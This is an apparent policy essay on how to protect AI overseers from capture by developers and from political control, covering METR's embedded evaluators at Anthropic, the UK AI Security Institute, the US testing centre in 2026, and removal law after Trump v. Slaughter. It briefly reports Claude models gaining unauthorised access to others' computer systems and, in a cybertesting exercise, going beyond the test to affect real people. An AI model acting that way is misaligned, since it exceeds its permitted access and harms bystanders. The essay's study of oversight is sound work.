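Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer should give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and included embedded evaluators in his November outline for legislation. Anthropic had already started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions.

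METR's involvement helped before it published anything. In August, Anthropic's staff found a batch of transcripts that an earlier search had missed while they were assembling material to share with METR. The batch contained a fourth incident in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems.

METR also got to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. The public statement was defensible but gave readers little sense of how close the company might be to doubling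 its research speed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They also thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The first embedded assessment also showed that the developer controlled which evidence became public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if speed is a danger. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

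A change to the scope of the work is more troubling. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. An overseer that can examine only the questions a company approves still depends on the company, even if it has good access for those questions.

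Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The point about staffing is fair, since METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The point about authority is the most important, because more staff would not have given METR the right to continue the check that Anthropic dropped.

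American nuclear inspectors have that right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC chooses and pays the inspectors, and it has normally limited how many years they can spend at one plant. Like the USDA's meat inspectors, resident inspectors can see problems that managers would not report. Amodei's proposal offers similar access, but until Congress legislates, Anthropic can end it.

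Legal authority does not guarantee that an agency will act on what it could find. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years, even though resident inspectors worked at the site. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, then let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner of an early shutdown had influenced officials. Officials above the resident inspectors made that decision, so better access would not have changed it.

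Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, but those supervisors can be captured. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's failures before the financial crisis and found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. That is a firsthand account of cultural capture, although one interview can't show how common it was. Having embedded staff report to a separate team that never works at the company would reduce the risk.

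### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has built up expertise without any legal power over developers. It recruits openly from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay but far below what leading developers offer their best researchers. People who take these jobs despite the lower pay presumably care about the work, which is some protection against the revolving door.

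Access took longer to secure. Leading developers agreed in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models before release, but by the following April most had not let the institute do so. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Developers may have become more willing because the institute could offer them help, including from specialists in weapons and cybersecurity whom a private company could not easily hire.

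By 2026 the institute could test a model without its normal safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

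The institute published a report on the incident in August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. It disclosed both its own mistake and the model's behaviour, which suggests that it was willing to embarrass itself and the developer. The case also shows that deep access can be dangerous when an evaluator lacks enough practical skill, so a government can't solve the expertise problem by passing a law on access.

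### The cost of strict separation

Excluding anyone with ties to a developer would be the simplest protection against conflicts of interest, but it could leave an agency short of expertise. Suppose 1,000 people could evaluate a frontier model well, of whom 700 work for developers and another 150 own shares in them. The rule would leave 150 candidates, so an agency that needed 50 would have to persuade one in three to join. It would probably end up hiring less capable people, who would then have to rely on developers to explain the models, which is the information capture the rule was meant to prevent.

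Shares are easier to deal with than past jobs, because people can sell them. Ian Hogarth, the investor who first chaired the British institute, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. American law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect their own investments, unless those investments are small.

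Someone who sells $5 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe about $1.2 million in federal tax. The government can let federal officials who have to sell postpone that tax if they put the money into approved investments such as Treasury bonds. Staff at a nonprofit such as METR do not get this benefit, but Congress could extend it to evaluators approved by a regulator. Postponing the tax would not help people who have to give up unvested shares.

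Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. That may be true, but those rules work because many thousands of accountants have no connection to any given company. Large firms with fewer social ties can have commercial ones. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also partners with the company to sell services that use Claude.

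A member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this conflict of interest and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work. Other evaluators could copy this safeguard, which is adequate for a tester whose results someone else can check but too weak for an official with the final say over a model's release.

Over time, an overseer could depend less on developers by training people who have never worked for one. Nuclear regulators could draw on engineers from universities and the navy as well as from power companies. AI has fewer sources of experts outside the industry, partly because few universities can afford to run frontier models. Public money for computing power would help create more, but it would take years to produce experienced evaluators. Until then, an overseer will have to hire many of its experts from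 the companies it oversees.

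## How can an AI overseer be protected from both developers and politicians?

An overseer that is free of influence from either developers or the president may still be influenced by the other, and protection against one can weaken protection against the other. If presidents cannot dismiss an official, one president cannot punish that official for being strict with a political donor, but the next cannot remove the official for coming to favour the industry. By the 1930s the railroads were among the strongest defenders of the ICC's independence.

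Congress has both hindered and helped regulated industries. It opened trucking to new competitors in 1980 against the wishes of established truckers, but between 2011 and 2015 it blocked rules that meatpackers disliked. Voters, through the people they elect, have a good claim to decide how much risk from AI to accept, but they have less reason to want politicians to decide whether a particular model passed a test.

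### From the Interior Department to *Humphrey's Executor*

The 1887 Act attached the ICC to the Interior Department, whose secretary approved the commission's staff pay and received its annual report. Congress ended that arrangement in March 1889, two days before Benjamin Harrison, a former railroad lawyer, became president. The usual explanation is that John Reagan, by then a senator, did not trust Harrison with the commission. If so, Congress separated the ICC from the executive branch partly to protect it from the railroads.

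The Act also allowed the president to remove a commissioner "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but did not specify whether these were the only permitted reasons. In 1903 the Supreme Court interpreted the same words in a customs law as leaving the president free to dismiss officials for other reasons, so ICC commissioners' protection from removal was uncertain for decades.

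President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the FTC, over policy differences. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid such dismissals because the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Humphrey was a conservative whom critics considered too friendly to business, so the leading case on removal protection was decided in favor of a commissioner whom a reforming president wanted to replace.

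### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves available

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. It added that independent agencies had been insulated from the president but "not from politics", since they often became more obedient to Congress.

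The dissenting justices replied that Congress and presidents had accepted removal protection since the ICC's creation, and that some decisions should depend on expertise as well as on who is in office. The ICC's record gives limited support to either side. The same removal clause covered commissioners when they refused the railroads' rate increases before the First World War and when they granted increases afterwards, so it cannot explain the change.

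The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning covers any agency that writes binding rules, judges cases or sues companies in the government's name. The table applies that reasoning to designs for a federal AI overseer.

| Design | Legal position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator with removal protection | Very probably unconstitutional | Courts would strike out the protection |
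| Regulator whose heads the president can dismiss | Lawful | The president can control its decisions |
| The same regulator, with quorum or supermajority rules | Probably lawful | The agency may be unable to act |
| Body with removal protection that only tests models and reports | Undecided | It cannot make a developer do anything |
| State regulator | The ruling does not apply | Congress can override state law |

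An AI agency is unlikely to get an exception like the Federal Reserve's. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a separate ruling the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, in which the Court voted five to four to uphold removal protection for the Fed's governors. That exception depends on the history of America's early national banks, and an AI agency has no comparable history.

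The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out what Congress can still do. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve a decision.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four to act. If the president dismisses the other two, the commission can do nothing until the Senate confirms a replacement. That would deter a president who wanted to use the commission against a disfavoured developer, but not one who wanted no regulation, which some developers would also prefer. The law could correct this by requiring the commission's approval to release a model, which would give developers a reason to want a working commission.

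A body that only tests and reports has the best chance of keeping removal protection. The majority noted that earlier cases had distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature", and it did not define the limits of executive power. It also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. A director of AI testing appointed by the Secretary of Commerce might qualify for protection on both grounds, but the argument would weaken if Congress also gave the director power over companies.

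### The federal testing centre in 2026

The main federal AI testing body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as CAISSI. Developers do not have to follow its advice.

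| 2026 | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | None officially; reports partly blamed hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer |
| May | Commerce deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | None |
| June | Officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews | A new executive order was taking effect |
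| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned | None |
| October | The administration planned to move three senior staff to the White House | Poor coordination with Commerce |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the April and May events. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, describes the June instruction as a pause while officials carried out the June 2 order. The order called for classified tests of advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

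Security is a plausible reason to withhold the results of cyberattack tests, but a weaker reason to withhold research on propaganda. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Secretary of Commerce that the centre had stopped publishing findings on how Chinese models repeat Communist Party messages, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to study this and publish where appropriate. Budd, a Republican, also asked for publication to resume. The centre did still publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with its British counterpart in July.

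Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20 that Fall was resigning after three months. Khanna's letter describes Fall as ousted, but the Commerce Department called the departure a resignation and, according to Quartz (2026), gave no reason. The director of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises The Information's account of the October plan. The three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the White House was involved before the move.

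In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked centre officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the October plan. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that President Trump had set up a new task force and commissioned a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

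The best case for the move is that the centre had little influence where it was. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested Mythos days earlier, but Transformer concludes that the test results barely affected the decision. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

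### Capture or political control?

The 2026 record is much better evidence of political control than of capture. The White House removed one director, administration officials stopped the reports, and the White House then took a larger role in managing the staff. No public evidence shows that a developer asked for any of this, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Burns's removal is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic controlled the centre, though Anthropic's competitors may have welcomed the removal.

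Industry may have exerted influence at a higher level. Transformer attributes the Mythos and Fable decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks and several business leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI. If a company persuaded a White House official to silence the centre, that could be capture even if every tester remained impartial. Proving it would require records of who asked for the halt and why.

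Political control can also encourage capture. Informal negotiations ended the export controls on Anthropic after only weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. If a president can take away a developer's products and return them after private talks, the developer has a strong reason to seek the president's favour.

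Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but warned of a similar danger. He said a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but not coordinated action by several. He wanted Congress and the courts to take back some of the agencies' powers.

The centre's small budget and staff are a third explanation for its lack of influence. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a two-year loan. The UK AI Security Institute had nearly six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

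### A single safety mandate

A law could make safety an AI overseer's only mission. The Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving its AI centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows that the June order also combines goals, making it national policy to promote both AI innovation and security.

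In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Having a single mission did not prevent the mistake at Davis-Besse, where concern for the owner's costs still influenced officials. The USDA has made some strict safety rules despite its dual mandate. A safety mandate therefore probably helps most by making a bad decision harder to justify in public.

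Its drawback is that nobody in the agency has to consider what people lose when a useful model arrives late. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to weigh the effects of delay without making it responsible for the industry's success. Moving the centre to the Department of War would create a different conflict, because the military wants to use the models.

### Published findings

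Publishing test results makes it harder for a developer or a politician to hide bad ones. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Budd's letter cites the centre's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Businesses could use that research to decide what to avoid.

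Evidence that publishing results improves safety is mixed. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, the restaurants became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the hospital data and found no convincing effect on illness. They thought an earlier *Salmonella* outbreak had distorted the comparison. Businesses choosing an AI model may pay closer attention to test results than diners do to hygiene grades, but that is a guess.

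A statute could require the centre to publish a summary of every test within, say, 60 days, or to announce that it is withholding the summary and explain why. It would then be illegal for the centre to stop publishing summaries altogether without explanation.

Publication could help attackers. It could also lead developers to deny the centre access to their models, which they still submit voluntarily under the June order, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a legal duty to provide models for testing.

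### A paid advocate for the public

A government can pay for experts to argue the public's side before a regulator. Many American states have an office that represents customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. In a 2014 study, Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns in states with such an office. These states may also be stricter in other ways, which makes the effect hard to isolate.

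The ICC appointed special counsel for general rate cases during its strict years before the First World War, which fits this finding. But a commission that already intended to be strict would have been more likely to appoint special counsel, so the counsel may not have caused its refusals in those cases.

An advocate's office with a $13 million annual budget would cost about 130 million American households 10 cents each a year. Deciding what the public wants is harder, because some people want powerful AI models soon and others want them delayed, whereas nearly all electricity customers want lower bills. Congress could instruct the advocate to argue only for reducing severe harm, and leave developers to argue for speed.

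The advocate would also need access to secret test results and protection from dismissal. If the president appointed the advocate, the White House could silence the office as easily as it silenced the centre. A group of state attorneys general, though also politicians, could make the appointment instead.

### Several regulators, and the argument over preemption

A second regulator can act on what the first one ignores, as the Justice Department did with the western railroads' rate agreement. In 2026 the British institute provided a similar backup for the American centre. According to Transformer, developers' published reports on Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses that the institute had found and none that the centre had found.

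The benefit of having two regulators depends on whether they work separately. If each misses a serious problem 30 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9 percent of the time. If both rely on the same misleading company report, they could both miss it close to 30 percent of the time.

Having several regulators does more harm than good if companies can choose between them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. An AI developer should therefore have to satisfy every regulator with authority over it. This would duplicate work and could produce conflicting rules.

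State laws already provide some of this overlap. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. Supporters of preemption answer that a national technology needs one set of rules, and that states lack the federal government's intelligence and specialist staff. They have a point about expertise, since few state offices could test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

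The strongest argument on the other side comes from 2026, when one administration silenced the centre, the main federal testing body, within a few months but could not dismiss a regulator in New York or Illinois. Developers can lobby governors too, as they did in New York, but they would have to win in several states. Congress could set national standards while letting states go further, or it could suspend preemption whenever the federal overseer lacked a quorum or stopped publishing.

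Congress has treated the centre's legal status separately from preemption. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer adds that House rules limited the amount. The broader Obernolte and Trahan draft, which combined the centre with preemption, stalled because most Democrats thought the preemption too sweeping.

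The committee's bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not by itself stop a president from choosing a compliant director. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave its parent institute and gain more powers, so Congress could still add a duty to publish.

### Court review

Courts can protect a regulator's work from both industry and political pressure by making officials explain their decisions. In 2021, a union went to court and got the speed limit on pork lines restored without having to prove that meatpackers had captured their regulators.

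Industry can use the same courts to disable a regulator, as railroads did in 1897. That risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Justice Gorsuch would go further and limit Congress's ability to give agencies broad powers. An AI law that only required models to be "safe" would therefore be easy to challenge, though detailed requirements quickly become outdated.

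Lawsuits also favour people who can afford them and who can show a direct injury. A developer that has been denied permission to release a model can easily do both. Someone worried about a future catastrophe usually cannot, so Congress could let state attorneys general challenge an approval. Congress could also confine judges to the evidence the agency had seen, which would stop developers from saving their best evidence for court as the railroads did. Judges could not have reviewed most of the centre's work in 2026, because no law required it to test a model or publish a result.

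### The proposal for a new agency

On December 2, 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart proposed a new expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and the protection of personal data. They argue that Congress has spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technology, and that rules for a few frontier developers would leave out the cloud, search and data businesses that AI depends on. They also reject an industry body as a substitute, since even FINRA relies on securities laws that Congress passed.

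A broad agency might be harder to capture because the companies it regulated would often want different things. For example, a cloud provider and a start-up that rents its computers would rarely lobby for the same competition rule. But the agency would have to divide its money and attention between safety and its other duties.

The proposal is also riskier after *Slaughter*. If the president could dismiss the agency's heads, the White House could threaten a developer with a failed safety test, a competition case and a privacy investigation at the same time. Congress could reduce that danger by leaving testing to a separate body that must publish its results, so the agency would have to act on evidence the public could see. Congress could also leave state laws in place, at least until the new agency showed it would enforce its own rules.
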